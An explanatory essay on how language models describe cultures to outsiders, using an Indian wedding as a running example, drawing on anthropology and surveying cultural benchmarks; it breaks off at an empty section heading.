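# How language models portray one culture to members of another

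## What a model does when it explains a culture to an outsider

Language models, the programs that generate text for chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now answer many of the questions people once took to a guidebook or to a friend who had lived abroad. A Norwegian invited to a colleague's wedding in India, for example, might ask a model what weddings there are like. The Norwegian is an outsider to the culture and the colleague is an insider. Outsiders are poorly placed to judge the reply because they usually lack the knowledge to spot its mistakes.

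The evidence that people learn about other places this way is indirect. *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (Qadri, Davani and colleagues, 2025) lists search, online education and travel planning among the services into which companies are building language models. Wikipedia's traffic provides further indirect evidence. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views were roughly 8 percent lower than in the same months of 2024, and it attributed the fall to generative AI and AI summaries in search results (Seets, Lieb and Smith, *Wikipedia at 25*, 2026). Page views don't show what people asked a model instead, or how many of their questions concerned another country. But search summaries do present a model's account of a place to people who never set out to consult a model.

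### A poor answer and its faults

Here is an invented reply to the Norwegian, and a poor one:

> Indians are a warm and deeply traditional people who put family above everything else. Their weddings are a dazzling riot of colour, where ancient chants rise through clouds of incense and the groom arrives on horseback like a prince. The celebrations last for days, and at their climax the couple circle the sacred fire.

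Much of this is true of some weddings, but the opening sentence is essentializing, which means it presents a trait as fixed and inherent in everyone who belongs to a culture. Many Indians care a great deal about their families. The sentence presents this as part of being Indian, which excludes a bride who married against her parents' wishes.

The chants, the incense and the prince are examples of exoticizing, which means choosing details or words that make a culture seem strange, picturesque or outside modern life. A plainer description of the same ceremony could say that a priest recites Sanskrit verses, and mention a microphone if the priest uses one.

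The reply's mention of the sacred fire is an example of flattening, the loss of variety within a culture, such as differences of region, class, religion, generation and dissent. Circling a fire is a Hindu rite, but about 14 percent of Indians are Muslims, whose marriages rest on a contract, and Indian Christians marry in church. Hindu weddings also vary. In the southern state of Tamil Nadu, the central moment is usually the tying of the *thaali*, a marriage pendant.

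Omission, or leaving out a culture or a side of its life altogether, is harder to catch because there is no sentence to point to. The draft doesn't mention food, cost, photographers, legal registration or what a guest should wear. A model can also leave out whole regions. None of the 280 travel recommendations that Qadri and colleagues collected from a language model named a city in West, East or Central Africa.

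The opposite fault is compression, which means understating the differences between societies. A more cautious model might tell the Norwegian that a wedding in India is much like one at home, with a ceremony, a meal and some dancing. That answer would offend nobody, but it might leave the guest unprepared for how long the event lasts or how many people attend. Compression is the easiest way to avoid the other faults, so a developer who penalizes every mention of difference will get bland answers that understate real differences.

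### How the answer arises

Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability it gives to the tokens that actually came next. The result is a base model. Given the words "the groom arrives on a", it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and "horse" may be much more likely than "motorcycle".

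To produce an answer, the software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The draw, called sampling, is random, but its results vary much less than that word suggests. *Training language models for controlled stochasticity* reports that when Google's Gemma-3 was asked to name cities, just four made up 75 percent of its answers. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) attributes part of this lack of variety to the training task, because predicting the next token favours likely continuations over unusual ones. Some chatbots also search the web before they reply, but the model still selects and words what goes into the answer.

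A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. This post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training often comes next. People or other models compare two answers to the same request, and developers adjust the model to make answers like the preferred one more likely. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use the comparisons to train a second program that scores answers. They then train the model to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for differing too much from its starting point.

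### Why the answer may be skewed

One reason lies in who wrote the text and in which language. Where developers release or describe their training data, English often makes up at least 90 percent of it, according to Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, although some powerful recent models also learn from a large share of Chinese. FineWeb, an open collection of web pages for training models, holds more than 15 trillion tokens of English. Its companion FineWeb-2 spreads more than 3 trillion words over 1,868 pairings of language and script, as *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports. (A word is often more than one token, so the two totals are only roughly comparable.)

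How far this reflects the web itself is disputed. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5 percent of websites, and the same firm's *Usage of Hindi as content language broken down by CSS frameworks* (2026) puts Hindi at less than 0.1 percent. OBDILCI's *MECILDI V1 FIRST RUN ON TRANCO SERIES* (2026) puts English at only 22 percent of pages on the million most visited sites. OBDILCI objects that earlier methods neglect multilingual sites, since a survey that records one language per home page will count a site offering thirty languages as English. The two counts also use different units, websites for W3Techs and pages on popular sites for OBDILCI. The dispute matters less for the Norwegian's question than it seems to, because the 90 percent figure describes the text that developers actually used.

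Where the text was written is harder to establish. Common Crawl (2026), the web archive from which FineWeb comes, groups its pages by the ending of their web addresses. This year 29.7 percent have European endings, 8.9 percent Asian and 0.6 percent African. Another 45 percent end in .com or .net, which don't indicate a location, so North America accounts for less than 2 percent. The table is better evidence that few pages have African addresses than of where the other pages were written.

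Wikipedia's contributors are even more concentrated in English than its articles are. According to Seets and colleagues, the English edition has about 7 million of Wikipedia's 66 million articles, but 45 percent of active contributors work on it. Hindi is the third most spoken language in the world, but its edition ranks 25th in page views.

Indians write a great deal in English, including some of the English text about Indian weddings. But in the 2011 census only about 11 percent of Indians reported speaking English as a first, second or third language, and they are on the whole richer and more urban than the rest of the country. An English account of a wedding in India is therefore likely to come from either a visitor or a fairly narrow group of insiders.

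Reporting bias is a separate problem, and it would remain even if every Indian wrote equally often. People write about what is remarkable and leave out what is ordinary. A visitor to a wedding mentions the horse but not the plastic chairs. A local newspaper covers a film star's wedding, but hardly anyone writes about a couple signing papers at a registry office. The text doesn't show how many registry weddings went unrecorded, so a model trained on it treats how often something is written about as a measure of how often it happens.

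Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment close to the Norwegian's question. In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, they had GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. When they asked simply for a wedding story, words such as "opulent", "regal" and "grandeur" were among the most central to the results. Reporting bias would produce this, but so might the request itself, since people expect a story to be more colourful than a description.

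The remaining reason is that post-training tends to reward the typical answer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, took 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had marked as equally correct, and compared the raters' scores for overall helpfulness with the probability that a base model gave to each answer. Raters leaned towards the more probable text, that is, towards the more familiar phrasing and content. Zhang and colleagues write the score as true usefulness plus α times the logarithm of the base model's probability, and estimate α at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model. If β is the strength of the penalty that holds the model near its starting point, then among equally useful answers the best-scoring policy follows a simple rule:

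new probability ∝ (base probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

If α is above zero, γ is greater than one, and the most likely answer gains probability at the expense of the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model describes a Hindu wedding in Delhi with probability 60 percent, a Tamil one with 25 percent and a Muslim one with 15 percent, and that the three accounts are equally useful. If γ is 3, the probabilities become roughly 92, 7 and 1 percent.

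Something like this can happen even if the raters are unbiased. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) gives the example of people who prefer apples to oranges by 70 to 30 and a model that expresses the preference at 90 to 10. The paper argues on theoretical grounds that the base model's leanings pass into the result through the penalty, even when the scoring program represents human preferences perfectly.

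Measurements on real models confirm the narrowing but show that preference training is not the only cause. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew sixteen answers to each prompt from successive training stages of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish every stage, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Across 15 tasks, the version for ordinary instructions ended with 34 percent of the base model's variety, and the version that reasons at length before answering ended with 38 percent. The reasoning version lost most of its variety during supervised fine-tuning on text from only two other models, before any preference training. Some of the loss is welcome, since the tasks include mathematics and a better model makes fewer different mistakes. Variety of wording held steady or rose. A Norwegian who asks the same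 question three times may therefore get the same wedding described in different words each time.

Further training does not always narrow the range of a model's output. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), small models trained on samples of an artificial language produced output that was less varied than the language in some conditions and more varied in others, depending on the amount of data and the starting model.

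Seth and colleagues argue that thin data cannot fully explain the results for India. Their plain requests produced a larger share of Hindu stories than the share of Hindus in the census, in all four states and for all three kinds of event. Asking for "a different" story barely changed this in three of the states. Yet text by and about Indian Muslims is plentiful in sources such as Wikipedia. They suspect a "winner-take-all" effect, in which a modest lead in the training text becomes near-total dominance in the output. They can only infer this, because OpenAI has not published the training text. An explanation can avoid this dominance by describing several families and religions, whereas a story has to settle on one of each.

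### Two neighbouring tasks

Researchers often test whether a model can answer as a member of a culture would, which resembles explaining the culture but is a different task. They instruct the model to reply as, say, a retired teacher in Lucknow, and compare the result with real respondents' answers. A convincing reply may be as one-sided as the teacher, but an explanation for a Norwegian reader has to report that the teacher's daughter disagrees. Models have trouble with the impersonation too. In the studies that Sourati and colleagues review, the replies often capture only the average opinion of a group and sometimes reproduce outsiders' stereotypes of it.

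Explaining another culture to a user is different from adapting to the user's own. If a Norwegian user asks how much to spend on a wedding present in Oslo, a good model answers by Norwegian custom. If the question is about India, the user's background should affect what the model explains and which comparisons it uses, but not the facts it gives about India.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained three models to favour one side of a cultural contrast, such as individualism versus collectivism, using everyday decisions with two reasonable options. The models soon chose the trained side on nearly every new question. With more training, they also became worse at following an instruction to answer from the other side, and in most of those failures they could no longer identify which option expressed it. To explain why a couple consulted their elders,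 a model needs this ability to connect a choice with the value behind it, whatever it would recommend by default. Further training on identification alone restored much of what the models had lost and left their default answers mostly unchanged. The original training was deliberately one-sided, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about commercial models, which are trained towards many aims at once.

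### The order of the checks

Anyone grading the invented draft first needs a standard for a fair account, including a reply to the anthropologists who distrust all general statements about a culture. They also need suitable questions, and existing benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule) include only some of these. They can then check which topics the answer selects and omits, whether its wording makes the culture sound strange, whether the differences it states are real, and whether it reflects the variety among members. A study of everyday norms provides part of the evidence on whether the differences are real. Practices that members themselves dispute, such as dowry, need separate treatment. The last steps are choosing judges, both insiders and outsiders, and finding ways to get a better answer from the model.

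## Deciding what a fair account of a culture looks like

Anthropologists have argued for half a century about how to describe other peoples, and some now distrust the word "culture". The historian William Sewell summarizes their objection that talk about culture tends to "essentialize, exoticize, and stereotype" people, and that it makes their differences from white middle-class Europeans and Americans seem natural. Taken literally, this objection would rule out any answer to the Norwegian who asks about weddings in India.

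Most of these arguments concern ethnographies, long accounts of a people by someone who has usually lived among them. A chatbot's reply might run to 300 words, and its reader may never read anything longer about the culture. A reply that short can't include some of what the anthropologists ask for, but it can include a surprising amount, because several of the faults they describe each come from a single careless phrase.

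### Describing what people mean by what they do

Geertz (1973), in *Thick Description*, takes an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Two boys rapidly close their right eyelids, one because of a twitch and the other to wink at a friend. A camera would record the same movement, but the winker is deliberately sending one person a message in a code they both know, without the rest of the company noticing. A third boy parodies the wink to amuse his friends, and he may have practised at home in front of a mirror. A thin description of all these acts is "closing the right eyelids", while a thick description distinguishes the twitch from the wink, the parody and the rehearsal.

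At many weddings in northern India, a relative circles a banknote over the groom's head and hands it to the drummer. A Norwegian guest might take this for showing off or for an elaborate tip. An aunt may do it to protect the groom from the evil eye, and a young cousin may do it because it's fun and looks good on video. An answer that mentions only the money would be accurate, but the guest would have to guess what the gesture means, probably based on Norwegian customs.

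Geertz was arguing partly against the anthropologist Ward Goodenough, who held that a culture consists of whatever a person has to know or believe to behave acceptably to its members. On Goodenough's view, describing a culture means writing out its rules. Geertz replied that knowing how to wink is not the same as winking, and that a list of rules misses what people are saying to one another when they follow or break them. But rules matter more to a wedding guest than they did to Geertz, because the Norwegian needs to know what to wear and when to turn up. A good answer gives such rules and adds the reasons where it can do so briefly.

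A fair account should give reasons that members of the culture would recognize. Geertz wanted descriptions of Berbers or Frenchmen to use the terms in which they understand their own lives. He added that such descriptions are still the anthropologist's interpretations of their interpretations, and he called them "fiction" in the old sense of something made, without meaning that they were false.

Members of a culture may also disagree about what is going on. Geertz's main example is a story he recorded in 1968 about events in the Moroccan highlands in 1912. Robbers from a Berber tribe in revolt against the French attacked the shop of a Jewish trader called Cohen and killed two of his visitors. Under an old trade pact, which the French had officially abolished, Cohen could claim several times the value of his stolen goods. He and an allied sheikh seized the flock of the robbers' tribe, the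 two sides negotiated, and Cohen picked out his sheep as damages. The French didn't believe that the sheep were compensation. They took them as evidence that Cohen was spying for the rebels, so they jailed him and kept the sheep.

Geertz also warned against accounts that fit together too neatly, writing that there is "nothing so coherent as a paranoid's delusion or a swindler's story". The warning applies well to language models, which write fluent paragraphs whether or not the details belong together. The poor draft combines chants, incense, a horse and a fire into one seamless scene, although a family might have only two of them.

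Geertz did not always live up to his own standard. Lindholm (1995) points out in *The New Middle Eastern Ethnography*, a review of six books on the Middle East, that Geertz later portrayed the region's people as a mixture of "restlessness, practicality, contentiousness, eloquence, inclemency and moralism". This is a list of character traits, similar in form to the draft's "warm and deeply traditional people". Lindholm also accuses Geertz's school of inconsistency, because it gave priority to local knowledge yet played down what tribespeople themselves said most often about their society, that it rested on a balance between lines of male descent. The anthropologists may have been right that people's behaviour followed other motives, but a reader who never hears the tribespeople's own explanation misses something they consider important.

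### Turning another people into an opposite

An account of another people usually implies one of the reader's own. The literary scholar Edward Said made this point central to *Orientalism* (1978), arguing that Western scholars had constructed an "Orient" as the fixed opposite of the West and that their work served colonial rule. Abu-Lughod (2012), in *Escribir contra la cultura*, the Spanish translation of her 1991 essay "Writing Against Culture", explains that scholars drew the line between "Westerners" and "Orientals" so rigidly that the differences might as well have been inborn. They then used those differences to explain how the region was governed, how its economies performed and what its people were like.

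A sentence can imply the same contrast while mentioning only one side. "Indians put family above everything else" implies that Norwegians put something else first. In her 1984 essay *Under Western Eyes*, Mohanty found this kind of contrast in a series of feminist books about women in poorer countries. Together, the books portrayed an "average third world woman" who was poor, uneducated, bound by tradition and a victim, which implied that Western women were educated, modern and free to make their own decisions. Mohanty says her criticism applies to anyone who uses the same methods, including women from the countries the books describe.

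Mohanty, discussing a book titled *Women of Africa: Roots of Oppression*, wondered whether anyone would write "Women of Europe: Roots of Oppression". Substituting another culture in this way can also test a short answer without making it longer. "Norwegians are a warm and deeply traditional people who put family above everything else" sounds absurd to anyone who knows a few Norwegians. The same sentence about Indians is no better supported, and it sounds better only to someone who knows no Indians.

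Said wrote that contemporary culture in the Near East was "guided by European and American models". Lindholm objects that this reduces the region to a distorted reflection of European stereotypes, with no substance of its own. Abu-Lughod reads Said more generously. She says he wanted to get rid of "Orient" and "Occident" so that writers would recognize more differences, including those that cut across both. Her reading is more useful for the Norwegian, because an answer can follow it by replacing the one large contrast between India and Norway with several smaller ones, such as those between a village and a city or between a Tamil family and a Punjabi one.

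Members of a culture draw such contrasts too, often with pride. Abu-Lughod's example is the Gandhian appeal to the spirituality of Hindu India against the materialism of the West. She calls this reverse Orientalism because it reverses the old ranking but keeps the fixed opposites. The colleague's father may well tell the Norwegian that Indians care about family while Westerners care about themselves. If many Indians say this, an answer can include the fact that they do, but describing Indians that way is a separate claim. An insider's approval therefore doesn't establish that an account is fair.

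Respect for a culture does not guarantee a fair account of it. In *Essence of Culture and a Sense of History* (1998), the philosopher Uma Narayan compares essentialist claims about women with essentialist claims about cultures. By the 1990s many feminists had stopped generalizing about all women, out of respect for cultural differences. Some of them began to generalize about "Indian women" or "Muslim women" instead, as though each culture were closed off from the others and had a single set of values. Cultural relativism holds that people should judge a practice by the standards of the culture it belongs to, and Narayan argues that some forms of it make the same assumption about cultures.

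A developer could easily reproduce the mistake by training a model to be respectful. The sentence "In Indian culture, parents choose the spouse" is polite and nonjudgmental, but it makes a woman who chose her own husband seem to have departed from Indian culture, when she may see herself as continuing a tradition of love marriages that her grandmother began.

### What a general statement leaves out

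Abu-Lughod, who did her fieldwork among the Awlad 'Ali, a Bedouin people in Egypt's Western Desert, goes further than Said because she criticizes generalization itself. She calls culture "the essential tool for making other" in a passage that Sheedy (2023) reproduces in English in *Lila Abu-Lughod*.

Her argument starts from how ethnographers work. An ethnographer talks to a limited number of people, who differ from one another, and then writes a sentence about the whole community. The sentence leaves out their differences, which makes the community look homogeneous. It also leaves out their doubts and quarrels, so their beliefs seem to form a coherent whole, and the changing circumstances in which they spoke and acted, so the community appears timeless. The community then seems to have an essence, and readers conclude that its members are a fundamentally different kind of person.

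Abu-Lughod's example is "The Bongo-Bongo are polygamous", a sentence about an imaginary people. It is a generic statement, meaning one that describes a group without giving a quantity, so it doesn't indicate how many men have more than one wife. She would rather ask how one Bedouin man and his three wives, whom she had known for a decade, live with polygamy. Their arguments and memories would show what it is like for them and how they dispute what is going on in their own household.

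The Bedouin she knew had several explanations for most things. When someone died in an accident, people variously blamed stupidity, the actions of relatives, the evil eye, fate or the will of God. The same people spoke the language of honour and modesty in some settings and recited poems of vulnerability and attachment in others. A writer who reported that the Bedouin attribute such deaths to God's will would have been right about some of them some of the time. This complicates the advice to give the reason that members of a culture give, because they may well give more than one.

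Geertz drew similar criticism. *A Polyphonic Nine Canto Singspiel* (Fischer, 2011) is a comic retelling of the debates of the 1980s. In it, Fischer has the anthropologist Vincent Crapanzano complain that Geertz's famous essay on cockfights in Bali describes the cockfight in general, as if every fight were the same.

Lindholm grants that stories about particular people are humane and a useful caution against abstract theory, but says they leave important questions unanswered. A student who reads a collection of them may want to know why Middle Easterners remain so close to their families despite modernization, or why tears are the proper response to a recitation of the Quran. Answering such questions about cause requires comparing cultures, which in turn requires categories. Lindholm also doubts that stories are kinder to the people in them. In her 1993 book, Abu-Lughod describes the lacquered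 bedroom furniture of some newly rich neighbours as grotesque. She admits that her subjects might have found a conventional, impersonal ethnography more acceptable.

Lindholm presents her as opposed to all categories. Whether or not that is fair to the 1993 book, the earlier essay is milder. In it she hoped that stories of particular people would complement other kinds of anthropology without replacing them. The remaining disagreement is about how much a writer may generalize, and Mohanty draws a helpful distinction. She accepts "women of Africa" as a description of women who live in Africa, but objects to sentences such as "all African women are politically and economically dependent", which appeared in one of the books. In such sentences, the writer has decided what the group has in common before examining any particular women, and then uses the group label in place of an explanation.

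General statements are also sometimes true. People never share all their habits, but they don't acquire them at random either. A Norwegian at a Hindu wedding in Delhi is far more likely to see the couple circle a fire than one at a wedding in Bergen. An answer that left this out to avoid generalizing would be useless, and it would also be an example of compression.

Stories are a poor remedy in a 300-word answer. An account of one family's wedding would fill it, and the reader would probably take that family as typical. A model also can't draw on ten years of knowing Bedouin people, so it would have to retell someone else's account or invent a family, perhaps in the "regal" style of the stories that Seth and colleagues collected.

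Sherry Vatter's "collective biography" of textile weavers in nineteenth-century Damascus, an essay Lindholm singles out for praise, is a better pattern for short answers. It generalizes about how masters and journeymen kept a sense of solidarity despite their difference in rank, but only within one trade, city and century, so readers know how far its claims apply. A sentence about Hindu families in Delhi today is also a generalization, but it is specific enough to check, unlike "Indians are deeply traditional."

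### Whose account it is

In *Partial Truths*, the introduction to the 1986 essay collection *Writing Culture*, which he edited with George Marcus, Clifford argued that ethnographies are always partial, both because they are incomplete and because they are written by people with a position and interests. The book's cover text suggests that the "exotic land" in Margaret Mead's account of Samoa, which later critics attacked as simply wrong, may have been a partial truth that reflected the concerns of her own time as well as a complicated encounter with Samoans.

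Abu-Lughod adds that outsiders have a position too. Someone who studied Algeria during its war of independence was there either as a French person or not, and local people knew which. She thinks anthropologists have been too quick to suspect bias in colleagues who study their own people, and should have recognized it sooner in everyone else.

Lindholm resists the stronger conclusions that some writers drew from this. The historian Edmund Burke III argued that facts owe their "factness" to how writers relate them. Lindholm jokingly asks whether an awkward style would then be reason enough to distrust a historical source. The objection is fair, because an account can be written from a particular point of view and still be accurate. Geertz made the same point when he wrote that nobody needs to know everything to understand something.

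Mead's name is on the cover of her book, so a reader can find out who she was, but the position behind a language model's account is harder to see. A chatbot blends the work of many authors into one confident voice, and the Norwegian cannot tell whether a sentence comes from a wedding planner in Mumbai, a British travel writer or a Tamil grandmother. Often the model cannot trace the source either. Its answer can still attribute opinions to the kind of people who hold them, and can mention that most of its training data on Indian weddings probably concerns expensive ones in cities.

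Quoting insiders helps less than it might seem, because outsiders can still control the account. Abu-Lughod asks readers to imagine male scholars who promise to "let women speak" in their books while men keep control of all research and publishing about women. Better wording in a chatbot's answer likewise leaves the same companies in charge of what the chatbot says about India. More recently, in *From the Politics of Representation to the Ethics of Decolonization*, Abu-Lughod (2025) turns from the writing of accounts to the ethics of how researchers work. A grader who sees only the chatbot's answer cannot assess that side of fairness.

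### A first guess that the reader can correct

People who train staff to work abroad cannot wait for anthropologists to agree on how to describe a culture, because their students leave soon. The management scholars Joyce Osland and Allan Bird accept that these students will use stereotypes, and ask which ones do the least harm. They call it "sophisticated stereotyping" to describe a whole nation by its place on a scale such as individualism versus collectivism. Such a description is not insulting, but it fails when people behave differently in different situations, so Osland and Bird want learners to correct it by paying attention to context.

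StudySmart's *Osland Article*, a set of study notes on their paper, lists conditions under which a stereotype can help. It should describe a group without judging it, and it should be accurate about the group's usual behaviour. People should treat it as a best first guess until they have direct information, then revise it from experience. This standard is less strict than Abu-Lughod's and closer to what a wedding guest needs.

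Its weak point is the last condition, because people may not revise the guess. *Rethinking Cross-Cultural Training*, a 2022 Social Science Space article, describes a long-term study of a team of Indians and Germans who were keen to learn about each other. They had little formal training but often discussed their cultural differences informally. Over time they met real differences in language, food and working patterns, but they also began to stereotype and readily accepted culture as both "cause and excuse" for their problems. One team cannot show how common this is, but the case illustrates Geertz's warning against treating culture as a force that makes people act, rather than as the context in which their actions make sense.

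*The Effect of Knowledge about a Group on Perceived Group Variability* reports two studies in which people saw a group as more uniform when they had no personal experience of it, and also when their stereotypes came from the media or from other people. Only the second-hand information made them more confident in applying the stereotype to individuals. The research did not concern chatbots, but a chatbot's answer is also second-hand information. After a short, assured reply, the Norwegian could see Indians as more alike and be more confident in applying that view to individual Indians.

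For this reason, an answer should clearly mark its guesses and include ways to improve on them. The Norwegian can ask the colleague who sent the invitation, since that colleague knows what this particular family will do.

### Six checks for a short answer

Six requirements follow from these arguments, and the poor draft fails most of them.

- Say who, where and when. The draft has only "Indians", and never mentions that the fire belongs to Hindu ceremonies. A phrase such as "at many Hindu weddings in Delhi" would repair this in six words.
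- Give the reason members give, or the reasons if they differ. The draft has the couple circle a "sacred fire" without explaining it. Many Hindus regard the fire as a witness to the marriage.
- Include the ordinary. Guests at a large wedding spend much of their time eating, chatting and queueing to have their picture taken with the couple, and the draft mentions none of this.
- Report dispute and change. Nobody in the draft disagrees with anyone, and its ceremony could be taking place in any century. Some couples want a smaller wedding than their parents do, and some prefer a registry office.
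- Say whose view this is. "Dazzling" is a visitor's reaction, which the draft presents as a property of the wedding.
- Keep real differences. Here the draft does better, because it tells the Norwegian that the celebrations can last for days. It should add that there may be hundreds of guests.

The last requirement conflicts with the others, since a writer who qualifies every statement may have nothing definite to tell the guest. Geertz's remark that understanding a people "exposes their normalness without reducing their particularity" describes the balance to aim for. An answer can pass all six checks and still be false, because a model can be wrong about Delhi as easily as about India. When members of a culture condemn one of its practices, a fair account needs more than a clause saying the practice is disputed.

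Here is an invented reply that does better:

> A lot depends on the family's religion and region, so it's worth asking your colleague which events the invitation covers. Many Hindu weddings in north Indian cities have several events over two or three days, often with hundreds of guests. The groom may arrive on a horse or in a car, usually behind a band. Later the couple walk around a fire, which many Hindus regard as a witness to the marriage. Guests don't always watch, and nobody will mind if you are still eating. In Tamil Nadu the main moment is usually the tying of a pendant, often in the morning. A Muslim wedding centres on a contract. Some couples now want something much smaller, and their parents may not agree. Most of what I know comes from written accounts, which cover big city weddings more than others, so your colleague is probably a better source than I am.

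This takes up about half of the 300 words, which leaves room for clothes and presents.

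## Choosing the questions: what existing benchmarks test and miss

The six checks apply to answers, so a grader first needs questions to put to the model. Writing them takes time, so most people would begin with an existing benchmark. The ones closest to the Norwegian's question deal with everyday facts, manners, opinions or stereotypes. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examines 20 benchmarks from an anthropological perspective and finds that most of the prominent ones treat culture as static facts or as attitudes that a survey can measure. A model could do well on those benchmarks and still produce the poor draft with the incense and the prince.

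### Everyday facts

*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is meant to test the ordinary knowledge that people rarely write down. People from 16 countries and regions suggested questions such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?", and the team turned them into 500 templates about food, sport, family, education, work and holidays. Five locals in each place then answered each question. In the short-answer version, a model scores a point if its answer matches any of theirs. In the multiple-choice version, the correct option is the locals' most popular answer, and the wrong options are answers from other countries.

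A high score shows that a model knows what a handful of locals consider typical, including the ordinary things that the poor draft leaves out. But Myung and colleagues wanted the same questions to work everywhere, so they dropped any that made sense in only one country, which would exclude a question about the Tamil marriage pendant. The multiple-choice version also leaves out questions on which no two locals agreed. Across the whole set, the most popular answer averaged 3.16 votes out of five. The only part of India in the benchmark is Assam, in the north-east.

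The 2024 scores are out of date. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition that used an enlarged BLEnD with 33 pairings of language and place. The organizers suspected that some newer models had been trained on the original questions, because two teams got perfect scores on the Chinese ones. On the new questions, the best team averaged 94.8 percent on multiple choice. The best average on short answers was 59.5 percent, which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 matched with a simple prompt. Some of the missing points are due to the scoring program, which ignores details such as accents and word endings but otherwise accepts only exact matches. When one team had people mark its Persian answers, its score was 18 percentage points higher than the program had given.

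*CulturalBench* (2024) has 1,696 questions on 17 topics. Five people checked each question, and a majority had to approve it for inclusion. OpenAI's o1 led in 2024 with 61.4 percent, but that result is too old to be of much use in judging current models.

### Manners and opinions

NormAd, according to AlKhamissi and colleagues, tests how models judge the acceptability of everyday behaviour in 75 countries. In an invented example, a guest at a dinner in India passes a dish with the left hand, and the model has to decide whether that is acceptable. A model that gets such items right could help a Norwegian visitor avoid a few mistakes. But the visitor wouldn't learn from the verdict alone who would mind, or whether they would excuse a foreigner.

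A newer test, *CultureForest* (2026), has models reason from cultural norms at three levels of difficulty. Leading models scored above 91 percent on the easy level and between 34 and 57 percent on the hard one. Several did worse on the medium level than on the hard one, including GPT-4.1, which scored 40 percent on medium and 52 percent on hard. The levels therefore probably differ in something besides difficulty.

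GlobalOpinionQA takes its questions from Pew Research and the World Values Survey, which interviews people in dozens of countries. In one World Values Survey question, respondents rate how important family is in their life, choosing from four options that range from "very important" to "not at all important". Researchers compare the model's choices with those of respondents in each country. A close match shows that the model's stated opinions resemble a population's, or that it can imitate them on request, but not that it can explain the culture to an outsider. The surveys are more useful as a human baseline with which to compare a model's claims about a culture's members.

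Even as a test of opinions, the method is fragile. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave 180 of these questions to five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They changed only the order of the options, or whether the model had to reply with a number or with the words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data. The comparison is slightly unfair as a measure of the models' instability, because a country's figure averages over many people, while a model that changes its answer on a four-point question moves by at least a third of the scale.

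Khan and colleagues found similar results in their other experiments. In one, models compared 600 pairs of job application letters that differed in a cultural trait, such as individualism versus collectivism. Asking for reasons before the rating changed the results significantly on three of the six traits. Telling the model to act as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach also changed them on three. When models were told to answer as people from a particular country, their answers differed more from real people's answers than the answers of people in different countries differed from one another.

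In the clearest example, Khan and colleagues retested other researchers' finding that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. GPT-4o again preferred some countries to others when it had to choose, but when it was offered a "no preference" option, it chose that for every pair of countries. Khan and colleagues accept that survey results may be stable in narrow cases, and they don't conclude that survey methods are worthless. Their experiments also measured opinions rather than descriptions, so they don't show that a model's account of a wedding would change as easily, but they are a good reason to ask for that account in more than one way.

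### Stereotypes

For *SHADES* (Mitchell, Al-Ali and colleagues, 2025), speakers of 16 languages wrote down stereotypes they knew from the places where they had lived. *SHADES* defines a stereotype broadly as a conventional idea of what some kind of person is like, which may be wildly inaccurate. The collection has 304 stereotypes from 37 regions, including "nail polish is for girls" and "good kids don't cry".

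Mitchell and colleagues tested base models by comparing each stereotype with a nearly identical sentence. If B is the shared beginning, S the rest of the stereotype and C the rest of the contrasting sentence, then:

bias score = (1/|S|) log P(S | B) − (1/|C|) log P(C | B)

|S| and |C| are the numbers of tokens, which keeps the longer ending from looking less likely merely because of its length. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "nail polish is for" a model gives "girls" a probability of 30 percent and "boys" 20 percent. Using natural logarithms, the score is about 0.41. The highest average that Mitchell and colleagues report for gender stereotypes is 0.43, from a large Qwen model in Chinese.

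Researchers have tested chat models with yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the following statement reflect a stereotype?" A model that passes can recognize a stereotype when somebody presents one, but it may still write stereotypes of its own. When Mitchell and colleagues gave models ordinary tasks, such as writing an essay, stereotypes about nationalities led to more stereotyping, and so did stereotypes that were not clearly negative. Calling a nation "a warm and deeply traditional people" fits both categories. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research that models can look unbiased in explicit tests and still hold biased associations.

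Newer work shows that such lists are awkward to reuse. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) automatically swaps the groups in SHADES sentences, as one might replace "Indians" with "Norwegians". Only 194 of the English sentences were suitable. For example, "Working women can't be good mothers" stops making sense if "women" becomes "men" but "mothers" stays. *StereoTales* (2026) comes closer to ordinary use. It had 23 models write stories in ten languages and found 1,580 associations between traits that appeared together more often than expected. Its human ratings came from 247 people in the United Kingdom, who are outsiders to many of the places where people speak those languages.

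### An anthropological reading of the benchmarks

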